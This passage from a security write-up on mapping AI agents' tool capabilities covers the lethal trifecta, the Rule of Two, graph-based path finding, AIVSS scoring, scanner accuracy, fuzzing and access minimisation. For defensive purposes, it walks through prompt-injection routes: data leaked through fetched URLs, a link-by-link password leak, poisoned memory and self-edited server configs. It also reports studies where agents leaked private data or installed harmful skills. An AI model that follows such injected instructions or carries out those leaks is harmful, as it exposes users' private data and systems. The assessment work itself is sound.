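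One server can have all three properties. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
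- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Outward action | Communication that can carry data out | Any external communication or change of state |
| Main harm | Data theft | Data theft and unauthorised actions |
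| If an agent needs all three | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |
| Unit | The tools an agent combines | One session |

The Rule of Two covers more harms than the trifecta. If an injected email makes an agent delete a repository, the agent has used properties A, B and C, but the trifecta does not apply because nobody steals any data. The rule is also more permissive because it allows all three properties under supervision, although Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

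A and C are allowed together even without supervision, but whether this is safe depends on which systems count as sensitive. For example, a malicious web page could make an office agent with only `fetch_page` and `post_comment` post a patch in a ticket, and the tracker's bot would put that patch in the test branch. The agent seems to qualify for unsupervised use because neither tool reads private data, but the tracker has to count as sensitive, and nobody could tell that from the list of tools.

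The order of calls matters too. Meta lets an agent browse the web and then open internal systems, as long as it loses the ability to communicate before the switch. The reverse order is unsafe unless the agent starts with a fresh context, because the contents of any private files it has read remain in its context even if it can no longer open them.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write such conditions as explicit logical rules. A rule can allow network access for a weather query but block it after the agent has read sensitive local data. Their system classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. It did much worse without its rules on tool combinations and on whether tools' effects match their declarations. Twenty scenarios are too few to show how the rules would perform on real workflows.

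### Every dangerous combination in the office agent

The labels for the office agent depend on facts about the company as well as the tools. Suppose that customers can read tickets and that only employees can add documents to the project folder.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Changes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | Yes | Yes, anyone can send mail | No | No |
| `search_files` | Yes | No | No | No |
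| `fetch_page` | No | Yes | Yes, in the address | No |
| `post_comment` | No | No | Yes, customers read tickets | Yes |
| `run_tests` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

`run_tests` completes the trifecta alone, because the code it runs can read the employee's files, fetch text from outside and contact any server. The other four tools form six pairs, and three of these complete it:

- `read_mail` and `fetch_page`
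- `read_mail` and `post_comment`
- `search_files` and `fetch_page`

A system with only `read_mail` and `search_files` cannot send data out, and one with only `fetch_page` and `post_comment` cannot access private data. A system with only `search_files` and `post_comment` could still leak a document by accident, but an attacker has no way to give it instructions.

Any three of the four tools include at least one dangerous pair, so 8 of the 15 possible selections from these four tools complete the trifecta. All 16 selections that include `run_tests` also complete it, bringing the total to 24 of the 31 possible selections from all five tools.

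These counts depend on the assumptions. If customers could add documents to the project folder, `search_files` and `post_comment` would become a fourth dangerous pair. If customers could not read tickets, `read_mail` and `post_comment` would no longer complete the trifecta, but they would still have all three properties in the Rule of Two, because posting a comment changes state.

An agent with 20 tools has over a million possible combinations, but an assessor needs to check only the 1,350 that have one to three tools. Because there are only three properties, any larger dangerous combination contains a dangerous combination of at most three tools.

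#### How a read-only tool sends data

`fetch_page` is easy to mislabel because its server can truthfully mark it as read-only, even though the address it requests can carry data out. An attacker could plant instructions in an email for the model to request a page on the attacker's site, with a passage from a private document added to the end of the address. The attacker would then find the passage in the site's logs, even if the page was blank.

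If an assessor overlooked that `fetch_page` can send data out, they would find only five of the eight dangerous selections, and all five include `post_comment`. If the company then removed `post_comment`, the assessor would report the problem solved, even though the agent could still send out mail and files through `fetch_page`.

Willison describes a PromptArmor demonstration of the attack against Google's Antigravity, a programming environment. Instructions in 1-pixel type on a web page got the model to collect credentials and code, then send them out by browsing to a malicious site. An agent can send data out in the same way by loading an image or by giving its user a link to click.

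Meta suggests letting an agent visit only URLs that come from trusted sources, and none that it has constructed. Both restrictions are necessary. If the agent were only barred from constructing URLs, an attacker's email could contain 36 links, one for each letter and digit, and the agent could leak a password by opening the links that spell it.

### How common dangerous combinations are

Noma Security examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. Noma sells AI security products, so it benefits from alarming figures, and this one covers only servers with external communication. But counting servers separately understates how many agents have all three capabilities,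 since a second server can supply whatever the first one lacks.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed count for skills. It applies a framework called SKILLREACT to 1,520 skills from ClawHub. The framework searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, then looks for ten forbidden combinations, such as those two together.

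Of the 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination on their own. SKILLREACT flagged 47,075 (22.25%) of the 211,575 pairs that these 651 skills form, because the two skills together contained one. The 211,575 pairs are only about 18% of all the pairs that the 1,520 skills could form. In the rest, the scanner had already flagged at least one skill by itself.

Most of the flags were false alarms. The scanner found 78,878 matches, and a pair can match several forbidden combinations. A human auditor checked 200 matches, 20 for each combination, and confirmed 39 as real risks. After weighting by how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of matches are real risks, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. That is about 14,400 matches, so at most 6.8% of the pairs would be risky, compared with the 22% the scanner flagged.

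The scanner raises so many false alarms partly because it relies on simple text patterns. A web address anywhere in a skill's code counts as network access, and the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as credential use. The combination of file reading and network access accounted for 43% of all matches, but the auditor upheld only 2 of the 20 sampled. Upholding one more would have raised the estimated share of all matches that are valid by about two percentage points.

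The only auditor saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding, and agreed with all 159 on which the models agreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the result and call for a second auditor who doesn't see the models' verdicts before deciding. Nobody audited the pairs that SKILLREACT passed, so its rate of missed risks is unknown.

SKILLREACT's figures are not comparable with Noma's. One of SKILLREACT's ten combinations is called "lethal trifecta", but it consists of credential access, file reading and outbound network access, not untrusted content.

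### Graphs of what can feed what

A graph can show whether data can get from one tool to another, which adding up their capabilities does not. Its nodes are tools or skills, and an edge runs from one to another if the first one's output or effect can meet a requirement of the second. A dangerous combination then appears as a path, for example from a tool that reads private data to one that sends messages. AgentFlow's prompt-to-tool query searches a similar graph of one program's code, whereas the graphs described here connect tools by different developers, who may not know of each other.

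#### Capability-flow graphs

Li and colleagues built a program called KnotScryer, which draws an edge between two skills only if four conditions hold:

1. The second skill accepts the type of data that the first produces.
2. The agent can see the first skill's output. A private log file does not count.
3. The agent can supply the second skill's input. One skill needed a login token that the agent could not provide, so it failed this condition.
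4. The skills' own files contain evidence for conditions 2 and 3.

One of their examples meets all four. A skill for the code-hosting service GitLab shows the agent public issues, and another skill installs and runs whatever project the agent names. An attacker can file an issue containing instructions for the agent to install a malicious project.

KnotScryer searches the graph for paths from private or untrusted data to a forbidden operation and drops any path that passes through an authorisation step or a filter. It then replays each remaining path with a marker to check that data would get through, and uses a language model to judge whether one plausible task could involve the whole path.

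The program found 612 chains among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. The researchers tested all of them with three agent programs and three models. They planted malicious content where the first skill would read it, gave the agent an ordinary task that used that skill, and allowed two attempts. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked. The lowest and highest rates, 51.1% and 96.9%, both came from GPT-5.5 in different agent programs.

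Simpler graphs produced far more candidates, but a smaller share of them worked. On a subset of 1,062 popular skills, a method that matched risk labels made 829,462 links, and one that matched data types made 1,047,207. With one model, GLM-5.1, 16.5% and 18.2% of randomly sampled links worked, compared with 85.6% of KnotScryer's 612 chains. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the 612 chains came from the full collection. On the popular subset, KnotScryer found only 13 chains, each of which worked in at least one agent program.

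Li and colleagues say they cannot measure how many chains KnotScryer misses, but their results suggest that it misses most of them. Without the second condition, the program found 126 chains in the popular subset, of which about 50 (40%) worked. With the full set of conditions, it had found 13. The label-matching sample also suggests that many chains are missed, since 16.5% of 829,462 links is about 137,000. Many of those may be near-duplicates, but 13 would be close to complete only if they reduced to very few distinct chains. Finding a chain with KnotScryer is therefore good evidence that the chain is dangerous, but finding none does little to show that a set of skills is safe.

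It is also unclear how many of the chains can only be found with a graph. A Cisco scanner that examines one skill at a time flagged at least one skill in 522 of the 612 chains and passed every skill in only 84 (13.7%). As the researchers point out, a warning about one skill does not reveal the chain, but a user who refused every flagged skill would still have avoided 85% of the chains. The study does not report how many useful skills that user would also have lost.

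#### HarmFlow

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, use a graph to generate tests. For each tool in their HarmFlow graph, a language model lists the preconditions, effects and potential harms. If P is a tool's set of preconditions and E its set of effects, an edge runs from tool *i* to tool *j* when

some effect in E_i can satisfy some precondition in P_j

For example, a sharing tool requires an existing document and permission to change who has access. Creating a document satisfies the first precondition, but reading one does not satisfy the second. HarmFlow adds an edge when one precondition is satisfied, whereas the closure computation requires all of them, so an edge does not mean that the second tool can run. The graph has 914 tools from 30 services and 29,367 edges, about 3.5% of the possible number.

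To make a test, the program picks a tool that could cause a certain harm and follows the edges backwards from that tool. A model then writes a harmless user request and a starting situation in which the path could end in that harm. In one 12-step example, the user asks the agent to settle a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent gathers the customer's address, payments and internal ticket details, then posts them in a channel that the company shares with an outside debt collector.

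As described, this leak needs no attacker. It can happen even when an agent follows the Rule of Two, which allows an agent with no untrustworthy input to both access private data and send data externally. Meta states that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios on each of four models. Of the 1,000 scenarios, 192 (19.2%) ended in harm, and the rate ranged from 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for GLM-5.2. An earlier method, in which a language model proposes chains without a graph, averaged 10.5%. The graph also led the agents to use an average of 41.5% of the available tools, compared with 13.9% without it.

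The rates depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Two language models judged each run, and it counted as harmful only if both found harm. Requiring only one of them to find harm would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. The judges found evidence of harm in the agent's first turn in only 1.1% of scenarios. The remaining harm came after follow-up messages that the test program had adapted to the agent's replies. A language model simulated the services, and each configuration ran once. Since the program designed every scenario to make harm possible, the results do not show how often an ordinary request would lead to harm.

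### What an edge proves

An edge shows that one tool could feed another, if the facts behind it are right. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, write the risk of a path π in context *h* as

r_π(h) = a_π(h) × q_π(h)

Here *a* is the probability that the agent follows the path and *q* is the probability that harm results if it does, neither of which a graph provides.

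The probability of the same path can vary widely between models. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 150 cases, each with one skill that finds a target and another that acts on it. When the agent had both skills, harm occurred in 33.6% of trials on average, but in 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. With only one of the skills, the average was 1.4% or less. The study's definition of harm helps explain this difference, because a trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on a target it had discovered, which normally takes both skills.

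Low-probability paths can still matter if there are many of them. For *N* paths with average risk *r*, Xie and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one harmful result as 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, the same formula as for repeated questioning of an agent. With *r* = 0.1% and 1,000 paths, it gives 63%. The formula assumes that the paths are independent, which is again doubtful because the same model chooses every step. A model that resists one attack will probably resist similar ones, so the true figure could be much lower.

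Running a path can show that it works, but the test has to isolate the effect of combining the tools. Wang and colleagues asked models directly to download and run a program using pairs of skills that SKILLREACT had flagged as able to do this. In the most tightly controlled version, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands in all nine trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once.

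These results provide little evidence about the pairs, as a control on six other models shows. Those models agreed to the same request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the flagged pair. The researchers accept this limitation, and conclude that the installed skills determine what is reachable while the model determines whether to use it. The experiment does not establish the first half of that conclusion, because the Claude models had a shell in every trial and could have downloaded and run a program without either skill.

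A failed run does not prove that an edge is wrong. In tests by Jung and colleagues, one path stopped because a database query lacked an authenticated source. The program added the missing steps and tried again, and the agent posted the company's financial holdings in a channel with 214 members. Of the failed paths that the program repaired this way, 15.5% went on to cause harm. An assessor should record why a path failed, because a later change to the agent may remove the obstacle.

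### Flows that the graphs miss

KnotScryer follows only data that the agent itself passes from one skill to the next. Li and colleagues leave shared files, environment variables and the state of outside systems to future work. KnotScryer would therefore miss the office agent's most damaging route, which connects `post_comment` to `run_tests` through the tracker's bot. The confirmation that `post_comment` returns to the agent is no use to `run_tests`. HarmFlow could represent this route only if somebody had listed the bot's action as an effect of posting a comment.

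An agent's memory can connect separate sessions. Help Net Security reports that one pattern in Noma's research is fraud in which an insider edits an agent's long-term memory so that the agent schedules small recurring payments. Memory can also allow an attack to bypass the Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time. An agent might read a malicious web page and save a note in one session, then treat the note as its own in the next, while handling private data and sending messages. Neither session appears to have all three properties. To prevent this, the assessor has to label the memory as untrusted content whenever an earlier session could have written outside text to it.

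One skill can affect another by making an action look safe. Xie and colleagues gave five models 401 requests each to install a harmful skill. On average, the models installed it 1.1% of the time when the request came alone and 83.9% of the time when another skill had first endorsed it in a security review. A graph that tracks private data and commands could miss this effect because only a favourable opinion passes between the skills.

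People can also complete a path. A colleague may run a command that the agent's comment recommends, or the employee may click a link that has private data in its address. Neither step appears in a list of tools or a log of tool calls. To include these paths, an assessor would need to add a node to the office agent's graph for each person or program that acts on what the agent writes, starting with the readers of its tickets.

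## Turning the map into ratings, tests and reduced access

A finished map usually lists more dangerous paths than a company can deal with at once. Rating them helps the company decide which to tackle first, and testing shows whether a path works in practice. The company can then remove the access that makes the path possible.

### What goes into a rating

A risk rating normally combines how much harm an outcome would do with how likely it is. For an attack on an agent, the likelihood depends on whether somebody tries it, whether the model follows the injected instructions and whether the model can complete the attack. The map is good evidence of potential harm, because it records which files, accounts and services a path reaches, but it is much weaker evidence of likelihood. Even the effect of the model's ability is uncertain, because a stronger model is more likely to write a working patch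 for the tracker's bot but may also be better at recognising a malicious email.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a rating scheme for agents called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It uses two formulas:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × ThM

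AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × M

- **CVSS** is the severity of the underlying flaw on a scale from 0 to 10, using version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for software flaws in general.
- **F** is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent, such as its autonomy. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1.
- **ThM**, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if no exploit is known.
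- **M**, the mitigation factor, is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

AARS is the extra risk that comes from the flaw being in an agent. It raises the rating part of the way from the CVSS score to 10. OWASP reasons that a database flaw does more damage in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

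### Scoring one path of the office agent

Take the office agent's most damaging path, which leads from a malicious bug report through the tracker's bot and `run_tests` to deleted repositories.

One of OWASP's worked examples is similar enough to reuse its CVSS score here. In it, an outsider injects instructions into an agent that can run code and reach internal systems. The attacker needs no account, a user has to take some action, and the harm is high both on the first machine and on the systems beyond it. These settings give a score of 9.4. An assessor could argue for a lower score in this case because the attack works only if the company has such a bot.

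CVSS 4.0 scores harm to other systems separately. OWASP tells assessors to base that score on everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents, which is what the closure computation provides.

The ten factors could score as follows, assuming that the agent keeps no memory between sessions.

| Factor | Score | Reason | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | Nobody approves comments or test runs | Map |
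| Tools | 1.0 | `run_tests` can run any program | Map |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Written requests determine the tool calls | Map |
| Context | 0.5 | Outside information affects decisions, but only about bug reports | Judgement |
| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same email can lead to different calls, with few safeguards | Judgement |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show the calls but not the reasons for them | Judgement |
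| Persistence | 0.5 | Memory lasts for one session | Map |
| Identity | 0.5 | Different tools use different credentials | Map |
| Other agents | 0.5 | The agent's comments trigger a bot | Map |
| Self-modification | 1.0 | The agent can write and run code | Map |

The sum is 7.5. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor, so:

AARS = (10 − 9.4) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.4365

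AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.4365) × 1.00 = 9.8365

The result rounds to 9.8, in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0.

### How much the judgements matter

The ten factors make almost no difference to this path's score. It would be 9.4 if they were all 0 and 10.0 if they were all 1, and both scores are Critical.

The mitigation factor matters far more. Partial safeguards would lower the score to 8.2 (High), and strong ones to 6.6 (Medium). Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, which reduces the maximum of 10 to 6.7, so no path that has them can rate above Medium, however much damage it could do. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and attributes it to a consensus among the scheme's designers. It requires evidence that safeguards work under realistic conditions before an assessor counts them as strong. This matters because accepting one untested approval step could distort this rating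 more than getting all ten factors wrong.

The factors matter more when the underlying flaw is mild. In one OWASP example, a flaw's score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 in an agent. For such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or adding human oversight, because fixing the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

The scheme also tends to bunch scores near the top. In eight of OWASP's worked examples, CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 become final scores between 8.9 and 10.0, and only one of the eight falls below Critical. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, so some bunching is natural. But if a company's own paths scored like this, the scores would do little to help it choose between them, especially as OWASP advises treating all scores in the same band as equivalent.

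That advice follows from the scores being ordinal, meaning a higher score is worse but the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. OWASP also warns against averaging scores for the same reason. But the formula itself adds and multiplies such numbers, so its results depend on step sizes that have no fixed meaning.

None of the ten factors measures how capable the model is or how well it resists prompt injection. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the same skills led to no harm with one model and frequent harm with another. Swapping those models could leave an AIVSS score unchanged, so the assessor should keep test results for the current model next to the score.

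### False alarms and clean scans

Companies often use automated scanners to find the flaws they rate. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these scanners are. The researchers built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different MCP servers. AI agents worked out how to install each server and repaired those that failed, so the researchers could run and test more than 37,288 of them.

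Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, so their ratings do little to distinguish the dangerous ones. When the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often disagreed.

Most of the flagged servers could still be unsafe, because one server can have several alerts. If a server had four independent alerts, each with a 40% chance of being right, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was right.

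Cankurt's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, a much smaller study of 33 servers that run on the user's machine, suggests why false alarms are so common. Pattern matching raised 27 alerts, of which Cankurt judged 6 to be real problems. Eight alerts flagged ordinary instructions about which tool to call first as prompt injections. Another nine flagged things that one browser-control server was built to do, such as running JavaScript.

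Those nine alerts may be false alarms for someone looking for flaws, but a capability map should still include the behaviour they flagged. A browser tool that can run JavaScript gives the agent that ability whether or not the tool's developer intended it. An assessor should therefore check whether a rejected alert was wrong about the behaviour itself or only about its being a flaw.

Scanners also miss attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test with 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. A scanner called mcp-scan detected four of the servers, all with malicious tool descriptions. The researchers generated the servers from a small set of components, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for attacks in general. The scanner may also have improved since.

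*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports results for Cisco's MCP scanner, which ran offline on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of those without one. These rates are so close that the scan result is practically useless for detecting tampering. If attackers had tampered with 10% of sessions, the chance of tampering would be 9.8% for a flagged session and 10.0% for one that was not flagged. The scanner read only what the server declared, so it missed changes to the code and injections in unfamiliar wording.

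The same study tested a program that monitors activity on the machine while the agent runs. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged every harmless session because the agent's normal behaviour triggered its default rules. A vendor that advertised its 100% detection rate without its false alarm rate would mislead buyers.

### What a low rating means

A low rating can mean that an agent can do little harm, or that nobody has found the harmful path yet. If a map records 80% of an agent's dangerous paths, and the worst one is as likely to be missing as any other, there is a one-in-five chance that the map omits it. The real chance may be higher, because a long path depends on several facts and the assessor has to discover all of them. If nobody had told the assessor about the tracker's bot, the path that scored 9.8 would not have been on the list.

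The map's coverage is usually unknown, so a report should state with each rating how the map was made and which parts nobody could examine. A remote server whose code nobody has read should be rated "unknown", not "low". OWASP similarly assumes safeguards are weak until someone shows otherwise, and it lists the lack of an authoritative tool inventory as a risk in itself.

### Using the map to plan tests

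Testers can use the map to see where hostile text can enter and which outcomes to look for. The office agent can receive hostile text through mail and web pages, and its map includes outcomes such as leaking a document, running new code and deleting a repository. These two sources and three outcomes make six pairs, each of which needs at least one test.

Attackers can also map an AI system. In *Know Your Agent*, Eliav, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should map an agent before attacking it, as they already do with conventional systems. Their program questions an agent from outside, builds a profile of it and uses the profile to design prompt injections for that agent. They evaluated the program on security benchmarks and a real coding agent. In their published summary, they describe the resulting attacks as stronger but don't say by how much.

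Commercial products work in a similar way. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Target Profiling* describes a service that questions the customer's agent before testing it and keeps what it discovers separate from what the customer provided. This is useful because a disagreement between the two may point to an error in the customer's own map.

#### VeriGrey

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, provide a comparison with a baseline. Their program uses fuzzing, a method that runs software on many altered inputs to find ones that cause trouble. A conventional fuzzer often keeps an input if it makes the software run a part of its code that no earlier input reached. This works poorly for agents, because the surrounding code can be the same whether the model decides to read a file or to overwrite one. VeriGrey tracks the order in which the agent calls its tools instead:

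1. It gives the agent an ordinary task, puts a simple injection in something the agent will read, and records the tool calls.
2. It rewrites the injection so that the unwanted action looks like part of the user's task, then runs the agent again.
3. If the attack succeeds, it saves that version. If the attack fails but the agent calls its tools in a new order, it uses that version as a starting point for further attempts.

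The tool calls help in the third step. A failed attack may still have led the agent to take an unusual action, and a small change to the wording might then make the attack succeed.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, VeriGrey was 33% more effective at finding vulnerabilities than a method that ignores tool calls. The agent used GPT-4.1, an old model by now, so the gain could be different for current models. VeriGrey did clearly worse without feedback from tool calls, which suggests that the gain comes partly from tracking the calls and not only from better-worded injections.

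Zhang and colleagues also started with ten malicious skills for the OpenClaw agent and looked for variants that would work. They found working variants of all ten when the agent used Kimi-K2.5, and of nine when it used Claude Opus 4.6. Ten skills are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the results show that an agent's refusal of one version of an attack is weak evidence that it will refuse another.

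These results support using observed tool calls to guide tests, but they don't directly measure the value of a map made in advance. VeriGrey gathers information about the agent during testing, so it could reveal a tool that the map omits. A tester who worked only from the map wouldn't look for that tool.

A sequence of tool calls leaves out side effects, so the tester also has to check the outcome. For example, the test patch can create a harmless marker file, and the tester can then look for that file on the employee's machine.

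### Removing access permanently

The map also helps a company find the change that prevents the most harm. For the office agent, the company could make the tracker's bot wait for a colleague to approve each patch, or run the tests in an isolated environment without credentials or a network connection. In that environment, the agent could still run its own code, but the code could no longer reach the employee's files or delete repositories.

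An assessor can test such a change on paper by removing the rule or permission and computing the closure again. If the closure still contains the harmful outcome, the agent has another route to it.

Permanent changes affect every task, though, and a tool the agent needs for one task may be dangerous in the next. For example, the employee might want the agent to run tests on Monday and only summarise mail on Tuesday.

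### Exposing tools one step at a time

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method that decides before each step which tools the model may use. The method relies on a contract for every tool, which lists the requirements and effects that the closure computation uses, plus a description, a cost, a risk level and any authorisation the tool needs.

The risk level is low for tools that only read information for the agent's own use, and medium for reversible changes such as saving a draft. It is high for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. Two people labelled the tools in the paper's benchmark, and where they disagreed the higher level applied. For the office agent, the contracts might look like this:

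| Tool | Requires | Produces | Risk | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | A request from the employee | The bug report | Low | None |
| `search_files` | The bug report | Related documents | Low | None |
| `fetch_page` | A web address | The page's text | High | Employee approves the address |
| `post_comment` | A ticket and a text | A published comment | High | Employee approves the text |
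| `run_tests` | A branch of the repository | Test results | High | Employee approves the branch |

`fetch_page` is high-risk because the model can send data out in the address. If an assessor labelled it low-risk, the model could use it without approval.

The method finds the best path from the current state to the goal, and exposes the next tool on that path once the tool's requirements are met. A medium- or high-risk tool also needs its authorisation. To choose between paths, the method gives each path π a score, and the lowest score wins:

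score(π) = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk

Each step adds 1 to a path's score in the paper's experiments, plus the tool's risk value multiplied by λ (lambda). The risk value is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The company sets λ according to how cautious it wants to be, and the default is 2. Suppose the agent needs last night's test results. Running the tests again takes one high-risk step and scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while two low-risk searches of the project folder score 2, so the method selects the searches. With λ = 0, risk would not affect the score, and the method would select rerunning the tests because that path is shorter.

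Suppose the employee wants to post a ticket comment listing related documents. The model first gets only `read_mail`, then `search_files`, and finally `post_comment` once the employee has approved the text. `run_tests` stays unavailable because it is not on the path. If the email contains an instruction to run the tests, the model can't carry it out, as long as the agent's software rejects calls to hidden tools. The software has to do this because a model can request a tool that is not on its list.

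#### Where authorisation comes from

The method fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation. The paper therefore requires it to come from a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation or a check by the system, and never from text the agent has read. The defence collapsed in a test that broke this rule.

Even genuine authorisation can be too broad. In one of the paper's examples, reading an email confirms who a reply should go to, based on the email's verified details rather than its text. If the attacker sent the email, those details may correctly identify the attacker as the recipient.

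According to the paper, the method also does not prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation. An employee who approves a long comment could overlook a patch inside it, and the bot would still apply that patch. The risk levels do not account for tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

#### The cost in completed tasks

On the paper's benchmark, the method never exposed a high-risk tool without authorisation, and no injection caused the high-risk call it was designed to trigger. Agents still completed the tasks that required authorisation. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern.

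The method only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed in the benchmark, but the benchmark suits the method. Each task has a clear goal, and the researchers wrote the contracts. Many real requests, such as "deal with today's bug reports", have no precise end point from which software could work out a path. If a contract omitted one of a tool's effects, the method might never expose a tool that the task needs.

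A company can measure its own agent's over-block rate, which the paper defines as the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because a tool they legitimately needed never became available. The rate doesn't include the time employees spend approving requests.

### Limiting access by role and task

Noyan's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes setting limits on an agent's permissions for a whole task instead of each step. The agent's role sets the most permissions it can ever have, a classifier estimates which ones the current task needs, and company policy forbids certain combinations.

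The office agent's role might allow mail, file search, web pages and comments. For a request to summarise today's mail, the agent would then receive only the mailbox token. A policy could also forbid combining mail and web access in the same task, which would block one of the pairs that complete the lethal trifecta even if the classifier had allowed both. The capability-minimization method has no such rule.

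Noyan's proposal also differs in withholding credentials as well as tools. If the agent's software hides `post_comment` from the model but leaves the tracker token in the settings file, code that the agent runs through `run_tests` can still read the token and use it. Removing the token during that task prevents this.

The evidence for this proposal is still early. Noyan created 600 artificial office tasks and labelled each with the minimum permissions it needs, from a list of 15. Human review of 60 of the tasks gave an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.967, where 1 is perfect. That score was calculated after disagreements were settled, so it probably overstates how often people would agree independently.

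Revising the tasks and the company policy together reduced conflicts with the role limits from 46 to 3. This doesn't show that agents ended up with less access, because raising a limit can also remove a conflict. Noyan states that the results do not prove that the design works in practice. The classifier's error rate will matter a great deal, because granting too little access makes the task fail and granting too much leaves the agent with access it doesn't need.

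The design also has an observe-only mode, which records requests that don't fit the task but doesn't block them. Before enforcing the limits, a company could run the office agent this way for a few weeks and check how many of the recorded requests were for legitimate work.

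## How and how fast a map goes out of date

A capability map describes an agent at one moment, and the agent may be different a week later. While the company tries out new limits on the office agent, somebody could update a server, widen a token's permissions or add a skill. An assessor who requests the tool list again will find some of these changes, but others don't change the list.

### What can change

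Six kinds of drift can make the office agent's map wrong.

| What changes | Example | Does a new `tools/list` reply show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The set of tools | The server adds `delete_ticket` | Yes |
| A description or schema | `post_comment` gains an argument for attaching a file | Yes, if the assessor kept the old reply for comparison |
| Behaviour under the same description | After an update, `search_files` searches the whole drive | No |
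| Credentials | An administrator allows the mailbox token to send mail | Rarely |
| The environment | Somebody installs the bot that applies patches from ticket comments | No |
| The agent itself | The agent connects itself to another server | Not if the assessor asks only the old servers |

A `tools/list` reply doesn't cover credentials or the environment. If the mailbox token gained permission to send mail, the entry for `read_mail` would stay the same, but code run through `run_tests` could then send mail in the employee's name. A token's wider permissions show up in the list only when a server offers extra tools to callers who have them.

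Even a change that appears in the list can cause trouble. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which has a tool for creating code repositories. If a call doesn't specify whether the repository should be private, version 1.3.0 makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The tool's listing changed along with the default, so comparing the two listings would reveal the difference. But if an operator undoes the update while an agent is working, the older version may receive a call that the model wrote based on the newer listing. If that call relies on the private default, it will create a public repository.

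The same paper describes changes that comparing lists would not reveal. In version 0.22.2 of DBHub, an MCP server for databases, a call could alter a database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejects the same call. This change made the tool safer, so an old map would only overstate the risk. But if someone reinstalled the older version, a map made while 0.22.6 was installed would record a limit that no longer existed.

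*ProbeID* (2026) counted seven tools that drifted in an eleven-week census of tool behaviour. It excluded a tool that lists the folders a file server may open, because the list changed due to a change on the researchers' own machine, not in the server. The exclusion makes sense in a study of servers, but a capability map would need the new list because it affects what the agent can reach.

An agent that can write files may also change its own tools. Tenable, a security company, describes a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. An attacker's message in Slack could get the agent to edit the file that lists its MCP servers, and Cursor would run the command added to that file before the user could reject the edit. The servers already in the file would return the same `tools/list` results as before, so an assessor also has to check which servers the host now uses.

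*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also names new versions of the model and of protocols such as MCP as sources of drift. If the office agent switched to a new model, its map would still be correct, but earlier test results could be out of date. Skills are a borderline case, because the same instructions can lead to different behaviour with a different model.

### How often registry records change

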